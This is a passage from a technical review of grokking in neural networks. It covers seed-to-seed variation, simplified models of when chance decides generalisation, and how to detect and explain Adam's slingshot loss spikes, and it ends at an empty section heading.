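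Rounding can still affect much larger models in other kinds of training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. They varied how the program divided each batch into smaller pieces, which changes only the rounding. Across six versions, the model solved 33–46% of the puzzles but admitted between 19% and 85% of its failures. Repeating a version gave identical results in all five checks.

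The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so training did not directly determine whether the model admitted failure. In grokking, the training loss also does not directly determine the answers on held-out cells. This similarity makes it plausible that rounding error affects grokking in larger models, but does not show how often it does.

### What to report

Fixing the thread count and device makes a run easier to repeat, but the run still shows only one of the possible outcomes, and not necessarily a typical one. The same is true of the stronger remedy in *CertiSum*, which adds all the terms without intermediate rounding and so gives the same sum in any order. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* describes exact repeatability as often impractical for GPU experiments and recommends planning for variation between seeds instead.

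A report of a grok-rate should include:

- what the seed varies (initial weights, data split, batch order) and whether each has its own seed
- the accuracy threshold, the number of test examples and whether success requires a delay
- the training budget and any rule for ending runs early
- the number of runs and successes, with a 95% interval
- for paired comparisons, all four counts, since totals of 74 and 81 out of 300 are compatible with anything from 7 to 155 changed seeds
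- the number of censored runs and the step at which each one stopped
- the numerical precision, including whether modes such as TF32 were on
- the processor or GPU model and the software versions
- the number of threads and whether the software can change it during a run
- a record for every seed, with its grokking time or last training step and its best and final held-out accuracy

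## Models in which chance decides whether and when a network generalises

Experiments with many seeds show how often networks grok, but rarely why one run succeeds and another fails. In a few simplified models, researchers can calculate the effect of chance directly. In some of these models, chance comes from the choice of training examples, and in others from the noise of small batches or from the initial weights, so the models give different predictions for an experiment that changes only one of these.

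### A classifier with one parameter

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, calculated an exact grokking probability for a classifier whose only parameter is a cut-off b. It labels an input number x positive if x is above b and negative otherwise. A gap from −ε to ε separates the true classes. Positive examples lie above the gap, at distances from its edge that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and negative examples mirror them below it. Any cut-off inside the gap classifies every possible input correctly.

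The training set contains N examples of each class. Training reduces the squared difference between x − b and the label (1 or −1), plus an L1 penalty λ₁|b| and an L2 penalty λ₂b²/2. The labels cancel because the classes are balanced, so in the limit of very small steps

$$\frac{db}{dt} = \bar x - \lambda_1\,\mathrm{sgn}(b) - (1+\lambda_2)\,b,$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of all 2N training inputs. Without penalties, the cut-off settles at $\bar x$. The L1 penalty moves that end point towards zero by λ₁, stopping at zero, and the L2 penalty then divides it by 1 + λ₂. The final cut-off therefore lies inside the gap if

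$$|\bar x| < e, \qquad e = \varepsilon(1+\lambda_2) + \lambda_1.$$

The quantity e acts as an effective gap. Whether the classifier generalises depends on whether the training examples happen to balance around zero.

For N = 2, the probability has a simple form. The gap cancels out of the mean, which leaves $\bar x = z/4$, where z is the sum of two exponential distances minus the sum of two others. Its density is $(1+|z|)e^{-|z|}/4$, and integrating from −4e to 4e gives

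$$P = 1 - (1+2e)\,e^{-4e}.$$

The probability is about 20% for e = 0.1, 73% for e = 0.5 and 95% for e = 1. More data also raises the probability. For large N, the mean roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2N}$. An effective gap of 0.1 therefore gives a probability of about 84% with 100 examples per class and 95% with 200.

The starting value of b does not affect the final error, so runs on the same training sample either all generalise or all fail.

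Žunkovič and Ilievski define grokking probability as the chance of zero test error at the end of training, without requiring a delay. This excludes runs that reach zero test error and then lose it. If the cut-off starts far above the gap and $\bar x$ is below −e, the cut-off moves down into the gap, where test error is zero, and then out the other side. By symmetry, this happens in half of all failures, so with N = 2 and e = 0.1 the chance of ever reaching zero test error is 60%, while the chance of keeping it is 20%.

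### The delay in the same model

Suppose the cut-off starts above some of the positive training examples, the lowest of which lies at a distance s above the gap. The delay between zero training error and zero test error is

$$t_G = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_2}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon + s - b_\infty}{\varepsilon - b_\infty},$$

where $b_\infty$ is the final cut-off. The starting value cancels here too.

With ε = 0.5, no penalties and the lowest positive example at 0.7, a final cut-off of 0.4 gives a delay of 1.1 time units. A cut-off of 0.49 gives a delay of 3.0, and at 0.51 the classifier never generalises. Almost identical training samples can therefore produce either a very long delay or a failure to generalise. Each further unit of delay requires the final cut-off to be about 2.7 times closer to the edge of the gap, so the probability of a long delay falls exponentially with the length of the delay.

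L1 and L2 penalties differ most when the gap is small, because L2 multiplies the gap while L1 adds to it. For ε = 0.01 and N = 2, the grokking probability is 2% without a penalty. It rises to 4% with an L2 penalty of strength 1 and to 95% with an L1 penalty of the same strength.

Žunkovič and Ilievski found a similar contrast in a model with D-dimensional inputs, where each class fills a ball. With an L2 penalty alone, the grokking probability falls exponentially as D grows, but a well-chosen L1 penalty keeps it above 91%.

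Initial weights can affect the delay in this larger model. With many training examples and weak regularisation, a network that starts with small weights in the irrelevant directions generalises quickly, after a time that depends on those weights. All other networks generalise after the same, longer delay. Fast generalisation is rare if the weights start with unit variance. With ten dimensions and ball centres 1.5 units from the origin, only about 1 in 20,000 networks would generalise quickly.

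### Escape from a metastable state

In these two models, the data and the initial weights determine the course of training. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, instead attribute the delay to minibatch noise, the variation in the gradient from one small batch to the next. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. Such a network learns separate input–output relationships, or features, and the number it has learned is its rank.

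L2 regularisation can stop the network from learning a feature. Let η be the true strength of the feature, s the strength the network has learned so far, L the number of layers and β the strength of the regularisation. The feature contributes

$$\tfrac12 (s-\eta)^2 + \tfrac{L\beta}{2}\, s^{2/L}$$

to the loss. With three layers, the penalty grows as $s^{2/3}$, which is very steep near zero. A small s therefore costs more in penalty than it saves in error, and training pushes it back to zero. A larger s may be stable, but the network has to cross a barrier of higher loss to get there. A state that survives small disturbances although a better one exists is called metastable.

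Minibatch noise occasionally pushes the network over the barrier, much as heat lets molecules react. The noise acts like a temperature proportional to α/B, where α is the learning rate and B the batch size. The Arrhenius law from chemistry then gives the mean escape time τ as

$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + c\,\frac{B}{\alpha},$$

where c is proportional to the height of the barrier. If the exponential factor makes the escape 100 times slower than τ₀, doubling the batch size makes it 10,000 times slower.

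Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer network with 170 parameters on data with two features. From random initial weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs. They then trained a network under stronger regularisation until it lost one feature, and weakened the regularisation again. This network took about 5,500 epochs to recover the feature. A network that had lost both features took more than 10,000 epochs to recover them, with a long pause after the first.

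Training and test error stayed close in these runs, unlike in ordinary grokking. A gap appeared when the researchers used only 25 training examples and again started the network in a trapped state. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply. The network never memorised the examples, because a linear network cannot fit such noisy data exactly.

### How well the escape law fits

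Ersoy and Wiesner measured the mean escape time at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the five means had an R² of 0.991, which supports the law. The test is less strict than this R² suggests, because the same plot would still give an R² of 0.91 if the escape time were simply inversely proportional to the learning rate. They kept the batch size at 64 throughout, so they did not test its predicted effect.

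The slope of the line implies an effective barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 they calculated for the lowest path out of the trapped state. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which a network with 170 parameters can move.

The value of 0.003 is doubtful, however. The text and the appendix give β = 0.32 for the trapping experiments, while a figure caption gives 0.03. The caption is probably a misprint, since the trapped networks came from training at values just above 0.36 and 0.42. But at β = 0.32 and η = 0.8, the loss formula gives a barrier of about 0.028 and a higher loss with the second feature than without it, so the network would be escaping to the worse state. At β = 0.03, the state with the feature is clearly better, but the barrier is only about 0.00002. The formula and the reported settings are therefore inconsistent, although the measured escape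 times may still be correct.

### What memoryless escape would look like

When the noise is weak compared with the barrier, escape is nearly memoryless. A network that has been trapped for a long time is no closer to escaping than one that has just been trapped. The probability that it has escaped by time T is then

$$\Pr(\text{grokked by } T) = 1 - e^{-T/\tau}.$$

If the mean escape time is 5,500 epochs, 17% of runs would escape within 1,000 epochs, 63% within 5,500 and 97% within 20,000. Restarting runs after any fixed number of epochs would leave the expected total training time at 5,500 epochs, provided each new run began in the same trapped state.

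Memoryless times also vary a great deal, with a standard deviation equal to the mean. A test with 200 seeds would easily distinguish them from a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20%:

| Epochs | Escapes if memoryless | Escapes under the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3,800 | 100 | 12 |
| 3,800–7,600 | 50 | 182 |
| 7,600–11,400 | 25 | 6 |
| Later | 25 | 0 |

If the runs have different training limits, the experimenter can estimate the share still trapped with the Kaplan–Meier method, and the logarithm of that estimate should fall linearly over training. All runs should use the same training data and initial weights and differ only in batch order. Otherwise an exponential tail could come from differences in the training data between runs, as it does in the one-parameter classifier.

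Ersoy and Wiesner report only mean escape times and do not test how the times are distributed, although 50 seeds per learning rate would have been enough for a first check.

Measured grokking times vary much less than memoryless escape predicts. Kataria found a median coefficient of variation of 8%, and Truong and colleagues reported that the delay varied by about 20% between runs with the same settings. If the delay consists of a fixed part and one memoryless wait, a variation of 20% means the wait makes up at most a fifth of the average delay. A series of at least 25 memoryless waits could also produce this variation.

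The first-passage model of Truong and colleagues fits this regularity better. In their model, the squared weight norm V shrinks exponentially after memorisation, and the network groks when V reaches a threshold V*. The delay is

$$\frac{1}{2\kappa\alpha\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V^*},$$

where λ is the weight decay, V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation and κ is a measured correction for AdamW, about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. If V has to fall to a tenth of its value, starting 10% higher lengthens the delay by only 4%. Small differences between seeds therefore cause only small differences in timing.

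### Is there a barrier at all?

Ersoy and Wiesner had to create the trapped states deliberately, and networks with random initial weights avoided them. In ordinary grokking, by contrast, a network reaches its memorised solution from random weights. Ersoy and Wiesner point to similar transitions in nonlinear networks, but measured escape times only in linear ones.

Minibatch noise also can't explain every case of grokking. The Ising experiment by Manning-Coe and colleagues had none, because each batch contained all the training images, yet most networks still grokked at the larger initial weights. With adaptive optimisers, slingshots are another possible source of sudden jumps.

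Even in deep linear networks, the direction of escape is disputed. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that minibatch noise can move such a network from a higher rank to a lower one but never back, if the regularisation and the learning rate are small enough. The data have little influence on a feature near zero, and the penalty shrinks it further. Ersoy and Wiesner report jumps in the opposite direction, from one feature to two. The proof may not cover their settings, but Wang and Jacot also conclude that treating minibatch noise as heat, which the escape law depends on, is inadequate for these networks.

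Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for a barrier between memorising and generalising in one-layer transformers that learned arithmetic mod 67. They estimated the entropy of each combination of training loss and test accuracy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that produces that combination. An entropy barrier would be a region with very few solutions between the two states. They found no entropy barrier and no barrier in the training loss. At low training loss, most solutions generalised.

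Zhang and colleagues compare memorisation to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves. In their account, the optimiser reduces the training loss so fast that the network gets stuck among rare, poorly generalising solutions, where tiny gradients make further movement slow. To test this, they designed an optimiser that seeks out high-entropy solutions. A network trained with it generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, even though the weight norm kept growing. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) builds on the same account.

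This is good evidence against a barrier in the training loss of these transformers, but it doesn't directly refute Ersoy and Wiesner. Their barrier comes from the L2 penalty, which Zhang and colleagues did not include in the loss they mapped. A map of only two quantities can also hide barriers between individual solutions with the same loss and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues leave open how explicit regularisation interacts with glassy behaviour.

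Chance can affect timing even without a barrier. *How to explain grokking* (2024) describes grokking as a random walk among solutions with zero training loss, from narrow regions into wide valleys. A random walk takes roughly the square of the number of steps a direct path would take. If memorisation takes 1,000 steps and the path to generalisation is equally long, grokking takes about a million steps, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run. The match depends on random steps being as long as directed ones, and a single training curve is weak evidence for that.

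### Near certainty in large samples

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a model in which chance matters less as the training set grows. Each of the n training examples has one weak but perfectly reliable feature, equal to the label times a small number ε, and d features of pure noise. The model multiplies the reliable feature by two trainable parameters, u and v, and gives each noise feature its own weight.

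The noise weights quickly fit most of the training labels by coincidence. The contribution of the reliable feature, θ = εuv, grows slowly at first because it grows in proportion to its current size. Test accuracy depends on the ratio of θ to the overall size of the noise weights, so it improves only later.

Let ρ = 1 − d/n. The slow phase has a time scale of ℓ = 1/(2ερ), and the effective weight decay is β = λ/(ερ). For a test accuracy of 95%, the phase diagram has four regions:

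| Noise features per example | Weight decay | Result as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Stays below 1 | Below a critical value of β | Groks after a time proportional to ℓ |
| Stays below 1 | Above that value | Never reaches 95% |
| Approaches 1 | β√(1/ρ − 1) below 0.61 | Groks after about ½ℓ ln(1/ρ) |
| Approaches 1 | β√(1/ρ − 1) above 0.61 | Never reaches 95% |

With 0.9 noise features per example, the critical value of β is 0.17. In each region, the probability of the stated result approaches 100%. Grokking does not require weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it.

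Chance still matters in smaller samples. The final value of θ is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative, where q is roughly the share of the variation in the training labels that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q averages about 0.1 and varies between training samples by about 21% of its mean. If λ/ε is also 0.1, the model learns the reliable feature from only about half of the training samples. With 10,000 examples and 8,000 noise features, q varies by only 3% of its mean, so a much narrower range of weight decays gives mixed outcomes.

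Grok-rates near 50% would then occur only with small training sets or at settings very close to a boundary. Most grokking experiments use small training sets. But in this model the reliable feature is present from the start, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct its own features, which may make the outcome depend more on chance.

### When only the initial weights change

Suppose an experimenter keeps the training data and batch order fixed and draws new initial weights for each run. The models make different predictions:

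| Model | Final outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter classifier | Same in every run | Same delay, if the cut-off starts above the lowest positive example |
| Metastable escape | Every run eventually generalises | From about 10 epochs to thousands, depending on whether the start is trapped |
| Reliable and noise features | Same in every run | Longer if θ starts smaller |
| Glassy relaxation | No numerical prediction | No numerical prediction |

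In the model with noise features, the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/θ₀, where θ₀ is the starting value of θ. With ℓ = 500 and no weight decay, making θ₀ ten times smaller adds about 1,150 time units to the delay.

In larger networks, the overall size of the initial weights probably explains little of the difference between seeds. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, note that random initial weight vectors all lie at nearly the same distance from zero. For 220,000 weights with equal variance, the squared norm varies between seeds by only about 0.3%. If the initial weights affect grokking in such a network, their direction is the more likely cause, for example through how much of a useful feature happens to be present at the start.

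Experiments show that initial weights can change the final outcome. In the study with two multiplication tables, networks trained on the same data learned different rules. Neither the one-parameter classifier nor the model with noise features can reproduce this, because each has only one final solution for a given training set.

The 16 networks of Opus and Lu, which shared a training set, are harder to interpret. Eleven grokked within 40,000 epochs, and the other five may have been slow or permanently stuck. If escape were memoryless with the same τ for all 16, each of the five would have a 69% chance of grokking in the next 40,000 epochs. Extending those five runs would test this with little compute, but the result would not be decisive because other models also allow late success.

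In Ootani's thread experiment, rounding alone changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, so the outcome does not depend only on initial weights and training data. In the one-parameter classifier, rounding could matter only if the sample mean fell almost exactly on the edge of the gap.

An experimenter could separate these influences by combining ten data splits with ten sets of initial weights and three batch orders, for 300 runs. If the training sample determines the outcome, all 30 runs on a split should have the same result. If minibatch noise determines it, runs that differ only in batch order should have different results about as often as runs that differ in split, initial weights and batch order.

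## Recognising the slingshot effect in a training run

Most simplified models of grokking leave out the instability that Adam can develop late in training. To test whether slingshots cause generalisation, an experimenter first has to recognise them. Thilak and colleagues, who named the effect, warn that it is easy to overlook and deliberately give no formal definition, so experimenters have to choose their own measurements and their own rule for identifying it.

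### The cycle step by step

A full slingshot has five parts:

1. The network classifies all its training examples correctly, with a very low loss.
2. The norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly. The features, which are the numbers the last layer receives from the rest of the network, barely change.
3. The training loss spikes, and the network misclassifies some training examples.
4. The features change rapidly.
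5. The norm levels off. Held-out accuracy often jumps at about this time.

The norm may then start to grow again, and one run typically goes through several cycles.

In the main experiment, Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on half of the division table mod 97. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁸, batches of 512 examples and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. Between those steps, the norm of the last layer alternated between rapid growth and plateaus.

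They measured feature change as $\lVert h_{t+1} - h_t\rVert / \lVert h_t\rVert$, where $h_t$ is a layer's output after step $t$. Feature change was small while the norm grew and jumped when the growth stopped. On four arithmetic operations, the curvature of the loss in the direction of the weight update also peaked briefly then.

### Which networks and optimisers produce slingshots

Slingshots also occur outside arithmetic tasks. Thilak and colleagues observed five clear slingshot cycles in a vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs. They also found repeated slingshots in convolutional networks, a six-layer fully connected network and a six-layer linear network, each trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images.

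They also saw slingshots and generalisation on all 18 arithmetic datasets they plotted. These datasets cover only seven operations, with up to four training-set sizes each, so they are less varied than 18 separate operations would be.

Adam, AdamW and the similar optimiser RMSProp produced slingshots, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not. The researchers trained SGD with momentum on division at three learning rates for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as their Adam runs. None of the three SGD runs generalised before training ended, though they might have done so later. The paper also reports no slingshots with Adagrad, an optimiser that adds up all past squared gradients, but gives no settings for that experiment.

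On larger CIFAR-10 samples (10,000 to 50,000 images), vision transformers usually reached their best test accuracy after the first slingshot began. This is weak evidence that slingshots help, because if most of a long run comes after the first slingshot, the best of many noisy measurements will probably fall there anyway.

### The epsilon sweep

Thilak and colleagues repeated the division experiment with different values of Adam's epsilon. Smaller values gave more slingshot cycles and earlier grokking. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the network showed no slingshots or signs of generalisation within 500,000 steps. Every network in the sweep that grokked also had slingshots.

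The value of ε that prevents slingshots depends on the task and the regularisation. In another of their experiments, a fully connected network learning to sort 256 artificial data points into eight classes still had slingshots at ε = 10⁻⁵. On modular addition without weight decay, they saw slingshots at ε = 10⁻⁷. With strong weight decay, however, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) report in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that training on addition mod 31 settles without spikes when ε is 10⁻⁷ or above.

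From these experiments, Thilak and colleagues concluded that, without explicit regularisation, grokking "almost exclusively happens at the onset of Slingshots, and is absent without it". The journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2024), replaces "almost exclusively" with "predominantly" but keeps "absent without it". Both versions are slightly inconsistent, because "almost exclusively" and "predominantly" allow exceptions that "absent without it" rules out.

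The claim also does not mean that every slingshot leads to grokking, and the 2022 paper's summary of its arithmetic runs has a separate category for slingshots without grokking. The claim does not apply to training with weight decay, where networks can grok without slingshots.

### What to record, and how often

The loss alone cannot identify a slingshot, but it shows where to look. A reasonable logging plan is:

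| Quantity | How often | Sign of a slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Every step | A sharp rise from a very low level |
| Training accuracy | Every step | A brief drop below 100% |
| Norm of the last layer's weights | Every 10 steps | Rapid growth, then a plateau |
| Size of the weight update | Every step | A sudden increase |
| Feature change on a fixed set of examples | Every 100 steps, and throughout a spike | Little change, then a burst |
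| Held-out accuracy | Every 100 steps | None: use it only to study the effect of slingshots |

Update size is a useful addition to the original list. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that updates to the last layer grew about fortyfold, from about 0.00001 per weight before a spike to about 0.0004 at the spike.

The detection rule should not use held-out accuracy. If the experimenter counts a spike as a slingshot only when generalisation improves, slingshots will seem to improve generalisation by definition. Some spikes make generalisation worse. Barron and colleagues trained a network without weight decay on a² + b² mod 97, and a spike near step 1,250 cut its test accuracy from 61% to 23%.

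Sparse logging can miss spikes. Suppose each spike lasts 50 steps and the experimenter records the loss every 1,000 steps. Each spike then has a 5% chance of appearing in the log, and if a run has five spikes, the log has a 77% chance of missing them all. Averaging the loss over each 1,000 steps is not much better, because a spike to a loss of 2 would appear as only 0.1. If storage is limited, the program can check the loss at every step and save the highest value since the last log entry.

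### Two rules for finding spikes

One simple rule identifies slingshots using two fixed thresholds for the training loss. A slingshot starts when the loss rises above 0.1 after falling below 0.01, and ends when it falls below 0.01 again. A researcher used this rule to find slingshots automatically in 100 runs on sparse parity, but chose the thresholds arbitrarily and did not test others.

The gap between the thresholds prevents one jagged spike from counting as several. If the loss jumps to 2, falls to 0.05 and rises to 1 before settling, the rule counts one event. If a run ends before the loss has returned below 0.01, the experimenter should record the unfinished event separately.

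Fixed thresholds can miss small spikes. A spike from 0.000001 to 0.05 is a 50,000-fold increase, but a threshold above 0.05 would miss it. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), limiting the size of the gradient or using a very low learning rate made the periodic spikes in grokking runs smaller and slowed generalisation.

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, used a relative rule instead. Let $\ell_t$ be the base-10 logarithm of the training loss. A spike begins when

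$$\text{mean of the next 10 values of } \ell \;-\; \text{median of the past 200} \;>\; \max(1,\, 6s),$$

where s measures how much the past 200 values normally vary. It is 1.4826 times their median absolute deviation from the median, which equals the standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve. The loss must therefore rise at least tenfold, and more if it was already noisy. With s = 0.3, the threshold is 1.8, which means a 63-fold increase. Spikes must be at least 300 updates apart, and a loss that becomes infinite or undefined also counts as one.

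The relative rule detects small spikes, but it can also count a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ as a spike, even though such a rise would not change any of the network's answers. Running both rules on the same logs shows how much the count depends on the choice of rule.

Karlov and Kravatskiy also tested whether the logs could be used to predict a spike up to 500 updates ahead. They trained two-layer transformers on addition mod 97 without weight decay, and tested their warning rules on 16 runs containing 23 spikes. One of the best predictors was the roughness of the loss, which compares its step-to-step changes with its overall variation. It gave advance warning of all 23 spikes, while an alarm based on the lowest recent weight norm caught only 14.

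The roughness rule gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. The reported rates imply about 94,000 scored updates, so the rule gave about 23 false alarms, or about one for every real spike. The rule is accurate enough to trigger denser logging or save a copy of the network, but not to count slingshots.

### Checking that a spike is a slingshot

Neither rule uses the weight norm, so each finds only candidate slingshots. The experimenter should then check whether the network had already fitted its training data, whether the norm grew before the spike and levelled off afterwards, and whether the features changed much faster during the spike than before it.

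A single bad example can cause a false positive. In a batch of 512, one example with a loss of 52 raises the average above 0.1 even if the other 511 have zero loss. Networks late in training often have very large logits, so one confident mistake can produce a loss that large. Measuring the loss on the whole training set shows whether many examples are affected.

Adam can also produce spikes without the slingshot's cycle of norm growth. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes how shrinking gradients reduce Adam's average of squared gradients, which enlarges its steps and makes training unstable. The gradients then grow, the average recovers and the loss falls again. The paper proves a version of this for a one-dimensional quadratic loss, which has no classes, features or last layer.

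The norm test can also miss some slingshots if it strictly requires growth followed by a plateau. Liu and colleagues found that the last layer's norm grew in clear steps when they normalised the features just before that layer, but grew continuously in a fully connected network without this normalisation. In the sparse parity runs, which used weight decay, the norm rose suddenly during the spike instead of beforehand. It is safer to report the number of loss spikes and the number of complete cycles separately.

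The rounding error that Liu and colleagues believe causes slingshots can occur even when the loss curve is smooth. They trained a convolutional network in batches of 256 images. After a million steps, the computed loss was exactly zero for about half the examples and the logits were growing rapidly, but no spike appeared. Recording the share of examples with exactly zero loss reveals the error.

### Catapults and the edge of stability

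Two other effects can make the training loss rise, and both depend on the curvature of the loss. When plain gradient descent moves through a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies its distance from the bottom by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate. If λ is greater than 2/α, each step overshoots by more than the last. At a learning rate of 0.001, this limit is 2,000.

A catapult occurs when the learning rate is large enough to exceed this limit at the start of training. The loss rises, the network moves to a region with lower curvature, and the loss falls. At the edge of stability, the largest curvature gradually rises to the limit and stays close to it, while the loss oscillates.

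| | Catapult | Edge of stability | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual timing | Early in training | Once curvature reaches the limit | After the network fits its training data |
| Typical loss curve | One rise and fall | Frequent oscillations | Separate spikes between long quiet periods |
| Last layer's norm | No characteristic cycle | No characteristic cycle | Often alternates between growth and plateaus |
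| Optimiser | Plain or stochastic gradient descent | Gradient descent or adaptive optimisers | Adam, AdamW, RMSProp |

Catapults are easy to rule out by their timing, but the edge of stability is harder. Thilak and colleagues distinguished it from slingshots partly because it was first described for full-batch gradient descent. Later work extended it to Adam, so the optimiser no longer distinguishes the two.

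Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and an experimental test. They prove that, with cross-entropy loss and under certain assumptions, the largest curvature approaches zero as the network's predictions become perfect, and they conclude that late training is far from the stability limit. This argument is incomplete for Adam, because the limit applies to the curvature divided by Adam's denominator, which also shrinks late in training.

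The experimental test is more convincing. A narrow network had loss spikes both early and late in training. Repeating the training in 64-bit arithmetic removed the late spikes but not the early ones. In other networks, computing only the loss in 64-bit precision was enough to remove slingshots.

An experimenter can run the same test on a suspicious spike by restarting training from a copy of the network and optimiser saved shortly before it, using the same batches but computing the loss in 64-bit precision. Small rounding changes can alter the course of training, so the new run should continue well past the time of the original spike, and the test should cover several spikes. If they all disappear, ordinary edge-of-stability oscillation is unlikely to have caused them.

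A spike's late timing is not enough to identify it as a slingshot. Liu and colleagues tried label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct answer a probability slightly below 1. This removed the slingshots but caused another kind of late spike, which they attribute to the edge of stability.

### How often slingshots occur across seeds

Liu and colleagues give the clearest count. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each, and all 20 runs had loss spikes. Another image network, ResNet18, had none, but the paper does not clearly state how many seeds it was trained with.

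| Experiment | Seeds or runs | Result | 95% interval for the share of runs with spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fully connected network on CIFAR-10 | 5 | Spikes in 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Liu and colleagues, VGG11 (a convolutional network) | 5 | Spikes in 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Liu and colleagues, VGG11 with batch normalisation | 5 | Spikes in 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Liu and colleagues, vision transformer | 5 | Spikes in 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
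| Liu and colleagues, division mod 97 | One seed listed | Spikes in a transformer and a fully connected network | Too few runs to be useful |
| Barron and colleagues, addition mod 31 with weight decay | 5 | Repeated spikes, but no count per seed | Cannot be calculated |
| Karlov and Kravatskiy, addition mod 97 | 16 test runs | 23 spikes in total | Cannot be calculated |
| Thilak and colleagues, all experiments | Not stated | Slingshots in many settings | Cannot be calculated |

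Pooling the 20 image runs gives an interval of 84% to 100% for the average over the four networks. The count covers only loss spikes, not the complete cycle.

Karlov and Kravatskiy found 23 spikes, but that total does not give a rate per run. Their runs lasted 8,000 updates and the minimum spacing between spikes was 300 updates, so all 23 could in principle have come from a single run. They also varied the learning rate, the training-set size and one of Adam's averaging constants, with only four test runs per configuration.

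The number of layers also seems to matter. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that slingshots were prominent in two-layer transformers but absent from many one-layer models, which grokked with regularisation. Computing the loss less precisely could induce slingshots in a one-layer model. A rate measured in one architecture may therefore not apply to another, even on similar tasks.

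There is little evidence on seeds for modular arithmetic, where the link with grokking matters most. The 2022 paper does not state how many seeds were used for the main division run, the epsilon sweep or the 18 datasets, and the abstract of the journal version does not mention repeats. If the epsilon sweep used one run per value, some of the differences in grokking time and number of cycles could be due to chance. Repeating the sweep with ten seeds per value, and recording when each network had its first slingshot and when it grokked, would show how much of the pattern is due to epsilon.

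## Why slingshots happen

Late in training, Adam divides very small gradients by very small numbers. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate α of 0.001, it can multiply a gradient by up to α/ε, or 100,000, whereas plain gradient descent would multiply it by 0.001. Every proposed explanation of slingshots relies on this amplification. They differ on whether the curvature of the loss, Adam's out-of-date averages, or rounding error triggers it.

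### The curvature bound

Thilak and colleagues suspected that the weight norm grows until the loss surface is too curved for Adam's steps, which then fling the weights into a different region. They illustrated this with a simplified optimiser that keeps no averages:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{|g_t| + \epsilon}.$$

Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature a. At a distance e from the minimum, the gradient is ae, so one step changes the distance to

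$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha a}{a|e_t| + \epsilon}\right) e_t.$$

The weight gets closer to the minimum if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires αa < 2(a|e| + ε). This condition is strictest at the minimum itself, where e is zero. Convergence is therefore guaranteed if

$$a < \frac{2\epsilon}{\alpha}.$$

With many weights, the same bound applies to the largest curvature in any direction. For α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam's bound is 0.00002. The bound for plain gradient descent at the same learning rate is 2/α, or 2,000, which is a hundred million times higher. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ increases Adam's bound to 0.02, which fits the absence of slingshots at that ε.

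Exceeding the bound removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause a spike. In the one-dimensional example, the weight eventually jumps back and forth across the minimum, always within α of it. A large spike would require many weights to overshoot together. If all 450,000 weights of the division transformer moved by 0.001 in one step, the weight vector would move by 0.67.

The main evidence for this account is that the curvature along the update direction peaked whenever the norm levelled off, but the loss spike itself could cause that peak. The second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit is q(1 − q), where q is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. This is about 10⁻⁷ when q is 10⁻⁷ below 1, but 0.25 when q is one half, so the curvature will usually rise once the network starts making mistakes. The peak would support the account only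 if the curvature rose before the loss did.

Thilak and colleagues also measured how far the weights below the last layer had turned from their initial direction. These weights turned further in runs with ε = 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁷, which had slingshots, than in runs with 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, which did not. But a larger ε also shortens ordinary steps when gradients are small, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the slingshots.

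The effect of the learning rate is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.00001 and found that smaller ones made slingshots more likely. The curvature bound suggests they should be less likely, because it loosens from 0.000002 to 0.002 as the learning rate falls. Liu and colleagues propose that large steps keep the network out of sharp minima, but that is hard to reconcile with their proof that curvature approaches zero late in training.

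### When the gradient disappears and returns

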